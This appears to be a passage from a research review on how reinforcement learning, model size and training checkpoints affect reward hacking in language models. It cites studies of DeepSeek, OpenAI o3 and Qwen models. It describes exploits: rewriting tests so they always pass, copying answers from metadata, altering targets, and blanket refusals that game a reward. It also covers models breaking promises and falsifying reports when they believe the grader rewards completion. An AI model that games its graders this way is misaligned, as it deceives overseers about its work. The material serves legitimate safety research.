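R1-Zero lacks the instruction and preference training that V3 received. DeepSeek ran RL directly on the base model, using problems in mathematics, coding, science and logic. The rewards came from rules that checked the final answer and its format. This training did not teach R1-Zero how a helpful assistant should treat a user's instructions or what it should refuse to do. R1-Zero might therefore exploit more often than V3 either because of its RL or because it lacks V3's instruction and preference training.

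V3 had little RL but did have instruction and preference training, while R1-Zero had much more RL and none of this other training. Because the models differ in both respects, the 13.3-point gap between them combines the effect of more RL, the effect of missing instruction and preference training, and any interaction between the two. Heavy RL might have added all 13.3 points to V3, or none.

R1-Zero probably follows instructions poorly because it was never fine-tuned. On IF-Eval, a test of whether a model follows explicit formatting instructions, it scored 46.6%, while V3 scored 86.1%. Dev1, an early version of R1 fine-tuned on a few thousand examples, scored 71.7%. DeepSeek then trained Dev1 with RL for reasoning, and the resulting model, Dev2, scored 72.0%, so that RL did not damage instruction following. One of R1-Zero's two main types of exploit was skipping or faking required steps, and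 a model that often ignores instructions may do this without any strategy for fooling a grader.

Yet R1-Zero completed 81.2% of the benchmark's tasks, more than V3, so it must have followed most task instructions well enough. This is surprising because R1-Zero scored 12.2% on Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing code in a set format, while V3 scored 49.6%, and *DeepSeek-R1* describes even the finished R1 as unable to use tools such as search engines.

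R1-Zero's RL is also unlikely to have taught it the benchmark's exploits directly, because it trained by writing answers for an external checker and had no workspace where it could read or edit the checker's code. If RL is responsible, it must have taught the model something more general, such as pursuing only the final result. That is possible, but we cannot tell from this pair whether the cause was such a lesson or a lack of restraint.

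Testing R1 would help, since it had both extensive RL and the training that R1-Zero lacked. A hacking rate near V3's would suggest that R1-Zero hacked mainly because it lacked restraint, while a rate near R1-Zero's would suggest that RL was the main cause. Comparing Dev1 with Dev2 would be better, because a single stage of RL separates them. Preference training can also lead to hacking as well as teach restraint. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final RL stage, because longer use could lead the model to hack the reward model.

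### RL on sound tasks and RL on hackable ones

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares models whose post-training differs in a more controlled way. The researchers began with two models they had trained to have a particular character, one using assigned rules and the other using rules grounded in values. They gave each model either ordinary coding RL or RL that rewarded hacking, then tested it on impossible coding tasks. On the LiveCodeBench version, the model with assigned rules cheated in 0.5% of cases after ordinary RL and in 52% after RL that rewarded hacking. The corresponding rates for the model with rules grounded in values were 6.4% and 13%.

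On impossible SWE-bench tasks, ordinary coding RL reduced cheating below its starting rate in both models. But the model with assigned rules went from 23% to 30% on another test of reward hacking, and both models lied more often on a test of honesty. RL on tasks not deliberately made hackable may therefore increase some kinds of misbehaviour a little, but the effect is much smaller than that of rewarding hacks. The difference between siblings depends on what the graders accepted as well as on how long the training ran, and a total such as R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts doesn't include what the graders accepted.

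*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with logic puzzles. A model has to find a general rule, such as that trains carrying red cars go east, but a weak grader also accepts a list of the individual trains that go east. In controlled training, RL with the weak grader produced such lists, and a stricter grader that accepted only general rules eliminated them.

The same work found this shortcut in GPT-5 and Olmo 3, which were trained using RL with automatic checkers, but not in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral, which were not. GPT-4.5 is the most useful of these because OpenAI used more training compute on it than on GPT-5, so the shortcut's absence is hard to attribute to a lack of compute. But the two models are not known to share pretraining, and GPT-5 may be better at noticing what a grader will accept.

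### Pairs from other developers

Thaman supports the DeepSeek result with comparisons within three other companies. In each, the models that lean more towards RL for reasoning had higher exploit rates. OpenAI's rates ranged from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, with o1, o3-mini and o4-mini in between. Google's were 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic's were 3.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

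These models are not siblings in the strict sense. Gemini Pro and Flash differ in size as well as training. The OpenAI models above GPT-4o are newer than it and have higher rates, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet is older than Sonnet 4.5 and has the higher rate. In order of release, the rates for Anthropic's Sonnet models went from 0.6% to 3.9% and then to zero, which does not look like the effect of steadily increasing RL.

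The labels are also a weakness because they describe a model's general style, not a measured amount of RL. Sonnet 4.5 counts as "production-aligned", meaning that RL was one part of broader safety and helpfulness training, but it may have had more RL in total than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If so, the Anthropic pair is evidence that other training can outweigh additional RL. In addition, if each comparison were a coin toss, all four companies would show a difference in the observed direction one time in 16.

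### Equal success, unequal hacking

The published table also allows a simple check on whether capability determines the exploit rate. Let *x* be a model's task success and *y* its exploit rate on standard tasks, both in percent. Their means are 83.1 and 4.6. The correlation is

*r* = Σ(*x* − 83.1)(*y* − 4.6) / √(Σ(*x* − 83.1)² · Σ(*y* − 4.6)²) = 55.8 / √(173.6 × 266.8) ≈ 0.26.

Differences in success account for about 7% of the variation in exploit rates. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.34 to 0.71, so the true relationship could be anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive.

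Comparing individual models is more informative. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 88.5% of tasks and never used an exploit, while o3 succeeded on 87.9% and used exploits in 11.8% of runs. The confidence interval for Opus's exploit rate ends at 1.3%, well below o3's interval. Success on these tasks therefore does not determine how often a model hacks. Some other difference between the two models has a large effect, and it could be RL, safety training or something else about how the companies work.

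The match is less exact than it looks, because a run can count as both successful and exploitative. For example, the o3 run that copied its answers from the metadata file earned full credit. o3's honest success rate is between 76.1% and 87.9%. The lower figure assumes that every exploit led to a success, and it is 12 points below the rate for Opus.

Capability may still have an effect despite the weak correlation. Leaving out the two Claude 4.5 models raises the correlation from 0.26 to 0.61, so the result depends largely on those two models. All 13 models are also within about 12 points of each other in success, which makes any relationship harder to detect. The correlation is 0.88 among OpenAI's five models and −0.41 among Anthropic's four, though samples this small can produce almost any value.

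Capability could strongly affect hacking under each company's recipe even if the two correlate only weakly across companies, because precautions against cheating can hide the effect, as they can in a trend over time. Among OpenAI's models, hacking does rise with success, but their RL for reasoning probably increased too. Success also measures final capability, so matching models on it has the ambiguity described earlier.

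### What a better pair would need

A better comparison would start with two published recipes, including the graders and the sources of the fine-tuning data. *Olmo 3* (2025) provides every training stage, checkpoint and data set for a family of open models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traces how 13 of the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints descend from one base model, and this lineage reveals problems that outsiders would miss in a closed model. The reasoning version, Think, was trained on about 2.3 million examples generated by two other models, one of them DeepSeek-R1. The general-purpose version, Instruct, started from the fine-tuned Think model. Both would therefore carry the influence of an RL-trained model, as V3 does, so comparing them would repeat that problem.

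Sibling models should also have the same instruction and safety training. Olmo's RL-Zero models meet this condition because none of them had any. Their developers applied RL directly to the base model, producing separate versions for mathematics, code, instruction following and general tasks, and later trained the mathematics and code versions for more steps. Comparing the original code model with its longer-trained successor would come much closer to isolating the effect of RL than comparing V3 with R1-Zero. But a 7-billion-parameter model may fail at long tool-use tasks before it has a chance to cheat, and RL could affect a model with no safety training differently from a commercial assistant. To learn about assistants, a developer would need to train all four models in the two-by-two table, giving the same instruction and safety training to both models that receive it.

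Finally, a comparison needs several amounts of RL, because two points can't show a rise followed by a fall. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed Olmo 3 Think through RL with a related test, which counts responses that favour actions such as evading shutdown or deceiving people. The rate was 25% after fine-tuning, 46% near step 200 of RL, and 12% at the end. Compared with the fine-tuned model, RL therefore appears to nearly double such responses if measured at step 200, but to halve them if measured at the end.

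## Varying model size in a fixed training environment

In a size sweep, researchers give models of several sizes the same RL, on the same tasks and with the same grader, whereas sibling models share their pretraining and differ in later training. The difference between two sizes estimates the effect of initial capability at a fixed amount of RL, *E*(*c*₁, *r*) − *E*(*c*₀, *r*). This estimate is valid only if size is a good proxy for initial capability and "the same RL" means the same thing at every size, and both conditions are hard to meet. Larger models hacked sooner in some published sweeps, less in others, and about as much as smaller models in still others.

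### How to run a size sweep

The starting models should come from one family, with the same pretraining data and the same fine-tuning before RL. Testing four or more sizes, spaced by a constant factor, can reveal a threshold or a reversal in the trend that two sizes would not show. Before RL, the experimenters should measure each model's honest success rate, its exploit rate, and its skill at finding exploits when told to look for them.

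The experimenters then use the same tasks, prompts, grader, RL algorithm, and numbers of attempts and updates for every model size. It is easy to change the grader by accident. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which tests a method for reducing hacking, the reward model was always the same size as the policy (the model being trained). The reference judge also changed, from an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the smaller policies to GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. This may be reasonable when testing a remedy at each size separately, but any difference in hacking between sizes could also come from the change in grader or reference judge.

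During each run, the experimenters save checkpoints at regular intervals. They score each one with the training grader, which gives the proxy reward, and with a stronger reference not used in training, which estimates the true reward. They need the whole curve because true reward often rises before it falls. Suppose a large model's true reward climbs from 50 to 70 by step 100 and then drops to 55 by step 400, while a small model's climbs steadily from 40 to 60 by step 400. The large model is far ahead at step 100 but 5 points behind at step 400. A study that reported only one of these checkpoints would miss either the large model's higher peak or its later decline.

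### The first sweeps

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied the size of neural networks in simulations of road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards and paired each with a true reward. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned a lower true reward. With four of those five, the true reward fell suddenly as network size increased, and the networks' behaviour changed qualitatively.

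In one traffic simulation, a network trained with RL controlled a car that had to merge onto a busy highway. The goal was to keep journeys short, but the proxy reward was average speed. Small networks merged, which slightly slowed the other cars. Large networks parked the car on the ramp. Highway traffic no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose, but the average journey took longer because the passengers on the ramp were stuck. The smaller networks' results gave little warning of this, so a sweep that stops just below the size at which behavior changes can look reassuring.

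Some falls in true reward were less clearly failures. In the COVID simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues scored this as worse because restrictions imposed before people see signs of infection have a political cost, which the proxy ignored. Someone who cared only about health and the economy would have preferred the larger network. In Riverraid, a proxy that rewarded surviving without shooting did no harm, since larger networks flew better and collected more points by passing checkpoints.

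A more basic limitation is that the study counts training time as a form of capability. Its concept of "optimization power" includes the number of training steps as well as model size, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. This merges two causes that had different effects in the game Riverraid. When the proxy penalized jerky movement too little, longer training caused reward hacking, and the true reward fell after an initial rise. The study reports no such fall for larger networks with what appears to be the same proxy.

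The networks also learned from RL alone, without the pretraining that gives a language model most of its initial capability, so a larger network began no more skilled than a small one and differed only in how much it could learn. The results are good evidence that greater capacity can make a harmless flaw in a reward harmful, but only indirect evidence of how the same RL would affect a more capable pretrained language model.

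Gao and colleagues started from pretrained language models. They trained policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy reward model, and used a much larger reward model as the true reward. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher true reward and gained less from training. Both policies' true rewards peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the starting model, and the gap between proxy and true reward was nearly the same. A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter reward model gave similar results. The researchers had expected the larger policy to over-optimize faster, and they warned that they could have missed a trend because they tested only two sizes.

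The conclusion that policy size made no difference depends on measuring optimization by KL divergence. After the same number of RL steps, the larger policy had diverged less from its starting point. If both policies peaked at the same KL divergence, the larger one must have taken more steps to get there, so counting steps would suggest that it over-optimized later. Reward model size had a much clearer effect, with larger reward models steadily reducing over-optimization when the policy was fixed at 1.2 billion parameters.

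### Sweeps in which size sped up hacking or made little difference

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a creative-writing experiment in which a decline came earlier in larger models, but only with one type of judge. The researchers trained Qwen3 policies of four sizes against a 4-billion-parameter judge. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge chose one, and the update made the chosen story more likely. A 32-billion-parameter judge, trained to predict which stories Reddit users had voted for, supplied the reference ratings. The experiment compared answer-only judges, which give a verdict straight away, with reasoning judges, which write out their reasoning first.

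The table shows when each policy reached its best reference rating under the reasoning judge, in runs of about 460 steps, and how much higher the best rating was under the answer-only judge. The ratings are Elo scores, which summarize many pairwise comparisons.

| Policy size | Peak under reasoning judge | Answer-only judge's advantage at peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | near the end | −35 |
| 1.7 billion | near the end | +113 |
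| 4 billion | about step 320 | +135 |
| 8 billion | about step 130 | +302 |

Under the answer-only judge, the 4-billion and 8-billion policies kept improving until near the end of training, peaking at steps 420 and 450. The reasoning judge was more accurate on a fixed test of human-written stories, so accuracy on ordinary text did not predict how well a judge would hold up under training. The reasoning judge's weaknesses also seem to have hurt larger policies more, although the estimates are rough, with a 95% interval of 158 to 573 for the largest policy's 302-point difference. Although the largest policy declined earlier, it still had the highest peak of the four under the reasoning judge, so a developer who stopped training at the right moment would have done best with it.

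The answer-only judges may only have appeared harder to exploit. The reference judge was itself an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may share their blind spots. At its peak with an answer-only judge of the same size, the 4-billion-parameter policy began 94% of its stories with the same line, which looks like a formula that both judges scored highly. When a different model compared the best stories from the two kinds of training, it chose the answer-only ones in 42 of 80 cases, little better than chance. Raychev and colleagues note that they did not repeat the training runs or identify why larger policies declined sooner.

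*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* also reports an effect in the direction the capability explanation predicts, since hacking appeared only above a certain model size in its environment. The Qwen2.5, OLMo and Llama 3 base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters all ended training with hacking rates of 45–50%, so model family mattered little there once a model was large enough.

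*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) found that model size made almost no difference to its main measure. The tasks were open-ended questions in medicine and science, and the grader checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether the answer mentions a particular fact. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was the open model GPT-OSS-120B. A criterion counted as wrongly credited if the training grader accepted it and all three frontier models in a reference panel rejected it. The main measure, calculated every 25 steps, was the share of newly credited criteria that were wrongly credited.

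With the weak grader, this share began near 39% on medical questions and rose by about 25 percentage points in policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and did not trend upward. The quality of the grader therefore mattered far more than a more than fourfold increase in model size. But the researchers used the strong grader only with the 7-billion-parameter policy, so it is unknown whether a 32-billion-parameter policy would have found flaws in it that the smaller one missed.

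Even with the weak grader, the same runs support different conclusions depending on the measure. All three policies ended with similar scores from the training grader, but the larger ones scored higher with the reference panel, so their gap between proxy and true reward was smaller, which looks like less hacking. Comparing when the panel's score peaked leads to yet another conclusion, since the peak came at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy, step 200 for the 14-billion one, and step 400, the end of the run, for the 32-billion one. The share of wrong credits also doesn't reflect the number of credits. If a small policy gains 100 new credits, 64 of them wrong, and a large one gains 50, 32 of them wrong, both have a share of 64%, but the small policy has twice as many successful exploits.

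*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) also found hacking at every size it tested. It trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on simple grid-based games presented as text. The agent receives a visible reward, while a hidden reward tracks the intended goal. In one game, Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps, but it can collect visible reward by stepping on and off a single arrow tile. In another, Absent Supervisor, a shorter path crosses a hazardous area that the agent should avoid even when no supervisor is present. At each size, RL increased the visible reward without improving the hidden one.

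They attribute this to the models starting out competent enough to find a rewarding routine quickly and settle into it before discovering the safe alternative. If so, more competent models might settle sooner, but the experiment is a weak test of that. The researchers ran the 14-billion-parameter model three times in only two of the four games, and in those two the visible and hidden rewards are identical, so no gap can arise. In Boat Race and Absent Supervisor, where a gap can arise, they stopped the model's runs before convergence because their budget was limited.

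### Sweeps in which larger models hacked less or followed no simple order

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found less hacking in larger models. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which accept images as well as text, to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse risky ones. The outcome-only reward depended mainly on whether the model refused, and the content of an answer earned nothing. The answer-aware reward also gave credit for words that matched a reference answer. A much larger model then judged whether each response was a hack, such as an unnecessary refusal or a generic reply that ignored the question. These are the hacking rates on questions with clear-cut labels:

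| Model size | Outcome-only reward | Answer-aware reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

With 320 test questions, the differences between the two largest models could be due to chance, but the drops from 2 billion to 8 billion parameters are too large to be explained that way. Better rewards helped at every size. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with the answer-aware reward hacked less often than the 32-billion-parameter model trained with the outcome-only reward.

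The outcome-only reward itself suggests why larger models did better. Refusing earned 3 points on a risky question and lost 1.5 on a harmless one, while answering lost 3 points on a risky question and earned 1.5 on a harmless one. If a model thinks a question is risky with probability *p*, refusing is worth more than answering by

6*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 9*p* − 3,

which is positive when *p* is above one third. Risky questions made up 36% of the training set. A model that could not tell the two kinds apart would therefore do best to refuse everything, though it would earn only about 0.1 points per question. A model that could always tell them apart would earn about 2 points by answering the harmless questions and refusing the risky ones. Leaving aside the small adjustments for length and repetition, honest decisions were the best strategy for a model skilled enough to make them, and blanket refusal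 was a fallback for one that was not.

Increasing model size did not make the outcome-only reward safe. On 54.9% of questions, the judge rated the 32-billion-parameter model's response after RL below its response before RL. This is probably because the reward penalized every word and gave no credit for a good answer, so even a model that made the right decision had little incentive to be helpful.

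Yao and colleagues also ran a stress test in which one exact refusal sentence earned 5 points on every question and most other responses lost 1 point. Honest answers could no longer earn as much reward as the refusal, and larger models' advantage became less consistent. For models from 2 to 8 billion parameters, hacking rates were 48–53% with the common RL algorithm GRPO and 67–68% with RLOO, a closely related algorithm. With a third algorithm, DAPO, the rate fell from 67.2% in the smallest model to 45.5% in the largest. A sweep using only one of these algorithms could therefore have found a large effect of size or almost none, depending on the algorithm.

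*Countdown-Code* shows most clearly that reward hacking need not rise or fall steadily with model size. The model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file and can also edit a second file that contains the test. Software can check the arithmetic exactly, so the true reward needs no judge. The eight models form four pairs, each with a smaller model of 3 or 4 billion parameters and a larger one of 7 or 8 billion. Only two models learned to cheat from RL alone: the smaller of the two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models and the larger of the two Qwen2.5 coding models. A study of only one of these pairs would have suggested that size prevents hacking or that it causes hacking, depending on the pair.

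After fine-tuning on the data set in which 1.2% of examples showed cheating, the general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B reached hacking rates of 80–90% during RL, while Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B stayed below 20%. Size alone does not explain this difference, because Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated. When the researchers removed the cheating examples from the fine-tuning data and ran the same RL on Qwen2.5 7B, its hacking rate stayed near zero and it learned to solve most of the problems honestly.

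Lack of ability doesn't explain the small models' resistance either. In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 examples with a higher proportion of cheating. Llama 3.2 3B then reached a hacking rate of about 80% during RL, even when only 5% of the examples, or 100, showed cheating. The original data set had contained nearly twice as many cheating examples, but among far more honest ones. Since the 3-billion-parameter model could carry out the exploit, the earlier difference between sizes must have come from something else, such as how readily each model learned a rare behavior from its training data.

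The two models also used different exploits. When Qwen2.5 3B could not reach a target of 57, it found an expression equal to 175 and changed the target to 175. The fine-tuned 7B model rewrote the test so that it always passed. Counting only edits to the test file would have detected hacking only in the 7B model.

### Why the results differ

Some exploits need much more skill than others. Any language model can refuse to answer a question, and even a 3-billion-parameter model can change a target number. Greater capability can't increase hacking much in environments with such easy exploits, because the smallest models can already cheat. Stopping a car on a ramp to raise the average speed of traffic took a larger network, and writing stories that exploit a judge's tastes probably takes some skill too. Researchers tend to plant simple exploits because these are easy to detect, so their sweeps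 are likely to understate the effect of capability. A result for models of up to 32 billion parameters that can cheat with one line of code is poor evidence about a frontier model that has to find a flaw in a large scoring system.

Being able to succeed honestly has the opposite effect. In the growth formula, a higher honest pass rate slows the spread of an exploit, and larger models usually have a higher pass rate on the same tasks. Yao and colleagues' main experiment fits this well, since the larger models were better able to earn the reward honestly. In Raychev and colleagues' writing task, no right answer would earn the full reward and a policy could always do better by pleasing the judge more, so skill offered no comparable alternative to pleasing the judge. To test this explanation, an experimenter could run the sweep twice, once with the same tasks for every size and once with tasks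 made harder for larger models so that every size starts with the same honest pass rate. If larger models hack less only in the first sweep, the benefit of size comes from being able to do the tasks honestly.

The hacking rate also depends on how hacking is defined. Yao and colleagues' judge counted generic or irrelevant replies as hacks, but a weak model may give such replies because it does not understand the picture. Some of the fall in the hacking rate could therefore come from better understanding. They also measured the rate in the finished model, so a difference between sizes may have existed before RL began. Experimenters should therefore report both each model's final exploit rate and the change from its starting checkpoint.

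Models of different sizes trained for the same number of steps may not be equally optimized. In the writing experiment, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion one at about step 320. If the larger policy learned everything, including good writing, two and a half times as fast, both peaked after the same amount of learning. Larger models did learn more per step in Tan and colleagues' mathematics experiments, but Gao and colleagues' larger policy moved a shorter distance per step, so comparing models at equal steps could err in either direction. Plotting true reward against proxy reward, as well as against steps, helps distinguish faster learning from a greater tendency to exploit. If the curves for different sizes coincide when plotted against proxy reward, the larger model reached the same trade-off sooner. If its true reward is lower at the same proxy reward,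 it is exploiting the grader more. This comparison requires proxy rewards on a common scale, which separately fitted Elo ratings do not provide.

A developer who plans to train for a fixed number of steps, say 400, whatever the model's size may not care about the distinction. In that case, faster learning is a real cause of extra hacking, and the comparison at equal steps is the right one. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because stopping earlier can address faster learning but not a worse trade-off.

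### Pitfalls of size sweeps

Parameter count can be a poor measure of capability even within one family. Before training any models, Çağatan and Zhao tested two versions of Qwen3 with the same 235 billion parameters on Boat Race. The version trained to reason at length scored 48.4 on the hidden reward, close to the maximum, and the ordinary version scored −9.1. Telling the ordinary version to complete laps raised its score to only 22.0. Post-training made a larger difference here than doubling or quadrupling the model's size might be expected to make.

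Size also doesn't measure a model's willingness to use an exploit it can find. In EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment, Qwen 3 32B and the smaller GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the unfamiliar exploits when asked to look for them. When not asked, GPT-OSS used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. In a sweep that mixed the two families, this difference in willingness would have looked like an effect of size.

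Experimenters may also change the training method along with the size, usually to save memory. *Countdown-Code* updated all the weights of its 3- and 4-billion-parameter models, but trained its 7- and 8-billion-parameter models with LoRA, which saves memory by updating only a small set of added parameters. Size and training method changed together in all four pairs, so the study can't separate their effects. In the image experiments, Yao and colleagues stored only the 2-billion-parameter model's weights at lower precision during the fine-tuning before RL. That may have contributed to the large drop in hacking between the two smallest sizes.

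Keeping every setting identical can distort the comparison between model sizes. The rubric study used one learning rate, which controls the size of each update, for all three sizes, and the writing experiment did the same for its four. A rate that suits a 7-billion-parameter model may be too high or too low for one with 32 billion, and a badly tuned model may appear resistant to hacking because it learns slowly. Tuning the rate separately for each size is better, but picking the rate that gives the highest proxy reward will favour the runs that hack most. Experimenters can avoid this by tuning on a copy of the tasks without the exploit, then using the chosen rate in the real experiment. They should also repeat a few runs at neighbouring rates to check that the difference between sizes does not depend on a single setting.

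The starting models have usually had some RL already. Researchers often choose released instruction-tuned models because, as Çağatan and Zhao found, small models with only pretraining often produce invalid actions. Developers may have given the sizes in a family different amounts of RL, or trained the small ones on answers written by a large one. If the larger models started with more RL, the sweep again mixes the effects of capability and RL intensity. Experimenters could avoid this by starting from checkpoints saved before post-training and giving them all the same brief fine-tuning to teach the task format.

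The most common weakness is a lack of repeated runs. Whether an exploit appears early, late or never depends partly on luck, as the discovery formula implies. If the true chance of hacking were 60% at both of two sizes, as in Wong and colleagues' runs on easier tasks, an experiment with one run per size would produce hacking at exactly one size 48% of the time, and researchers could mistake this for an effect of size. With three runs per size, the chance that all three hack at one size and none do at the other is under 3%. Mahmoud and colleagues give confidence intervals, but acknowledge that these reflect the choice of test questions, not luck in training.

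Repeated runs take the most compute at the largest model sizes, where researchers most want them. The 32-billion-parameter run in the rubric study took 32 processors about four days, or 128 processor-days, while the 7-billion-parameter run took about 24 processor-days. The compute used for the larger run would have covered five repeats of the smaller one. Running several repeats at each of the smaller sizes first would show how much results vary by chance, and therefore how large a difference researchers should require from a single large run before attributing it to size.

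## Varying reinforcement learning from one starting model

A size sweep varies the model and tries to keep the RL the same. Researchers can also start from one model and vary how much RL it gets. Checkpoints from one run differ only in how much of that run they have been through, so comparing them estimates the total effect of RL and avoids the main weakness of the DeepSeek pair. But final capability usually grows during the run too, so the comparison alone can't show whether RL made the model more inclined to hack or only better at it.

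### How to compare checkpoints

Before training starts, the experimenters choose the steps at which they will save checkpoints. They test the starting model and every checkpoint on the same held-out tasks, with the same prompts, the same number of attempts and the same exploits available. As in a size sweep, they also measure each checkpoint's honest success rate and its skill at finding exploits. If the exploit rate rises while that skill stays level, the model's disposition has probably changed. If both rise, the cause could be greater skill or a changed disposition.

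One run is rarely enough, because two runs that start from the same model and train for the same number of steps can differ greatly in how much hacking occurs. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 RL runs of small Qwen3 models on programming problems, and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks. When they used five runs of a recipe to predict the median onset in five other runs of the same recipe, the prediction was off by 24% on average. The order of the training problems also mattered. Going from easy problems to hard ones made hacking worse, and the best orderings they found let models train almost twice as long before hacking took over.

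Two checkpoints are not enough either, as the rise and fall of undesirable responses during Olmo 3 Think's training showed. In one run in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model learned to hack, collapsed until it earned almost no reward, and then learned to hack again more robustly.

### Reward-seeking during the training of o3

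The most detailed checkpoint study of a commercial model is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research. It tested four checkpoints, from early to late, of an OpenAI o3 run that trained for capability, without safety training.

They measured reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' shorter account, points out that reward-seeking and reward hacking do not imply each other. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering a grader, and a reward-seeking model will behave well if it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour. In the causal diagram, reward-seeking is part of the model's disposition, so an increase in it is only indirect evidence that the exploit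 rate has increased.

Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model trying to score well with its grader and a model trying to do what its developers intend will act identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning to change what the model believed about the grader. This method trains a model on invented articles, memos and papers written as if some claim were true. They chose it over simply stating the claim in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the claim or recognize it as a test.

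One of the claims concerned two ways to build a list in the programming language Python, a compact "comprehension" and an explicit loop. The researchers made two copies of a checkpoint. They trained one on about 9,200 documents, half of which described an OpenAI grader that rewards comprehensions and half of which described users who prefer loops. They trained the other copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then wrote code for tasks in which either style would work. The grader gap is

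*R*(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − *R*(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions),

where *R* is the share of programs that use comprehensions. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The opposing preference is necessary because a model that wants to please users might otherwise infer that users like whatever the grader likes. This happened in early trials. The documents also never showed an AI acting on the preferences, since the model could then have imitated it.

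Højmark and colleagues repeated the procedure for three features of coding style and for every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. This took 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks and calculated the probability that the gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first:

| Coding tasks | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
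|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tasks that require breaking a promise | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Tasks with an ethical dilemma | 0.17 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Programming exercises in a real workspace | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Average of all 14 sets | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The average rise is clear, but the results for individual sets are mixed. In the ethical dilemmas, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank. On the programming exercises, which most resemble ordinary coding work, the evidence of a rise is weak. The researchers do not know why. The models may seek reward less on such tasks, or recall the documents less often.

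A further experiment replaced coding style with honesty. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty, and the other set reversed the two. In the test, the model could finish a coding task only with a certain editing tool, and it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

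| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference grew almost fivefold in percentage points. It also grew in log-odds, from about 0.7 to 4.2, so the growth was not an artifact of the percentage scale. A test in which the model could falsify a regulatory report showed the same pattern. When the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise less often than the early one. If the model took an ordinary honesty test for a graded exercise, its score could therefore have improved during the same RL that made its honesty more conditional.

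More direct measures changed little. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints examined took actions aimed at the grader in 39% and 42% of transcripts, and reasoned openly about the grader in 30% and 32%. Højmark and colleagues consider these measures less reliable, because a model can act on beliefs it never writes down and may behave differently when it suspects a test. But because these measures changed so little, the evidence for a rise depends heavily on the fine-tuning method.

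### What else changes during a run

The late checkpoint was both more capable and more heavily optimized. It might follow the grader more often only because it was better at learning from the documents, or because it reasoned for longer and had more chances to remember them. Højmark and colleagues examined these and several other explanations in an appendix.

Better learning of the documents can't easily explain the trend, because every checkpoint recalled the grader's preferences almost perfectly when asked directly. While working on tasks, however, later checkpoints mentioned the documents more often and attributed the preferences more accurately. On one set of tasks, the share of correct attributions rose from 63% to 94%. Longer reasoning does not seem to be the cause either, since late checkpoints still had the larger gap among attempts of similar length. The trend also held when the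 researchers used raw percentages instead of log-odds and when they included garbled responses.

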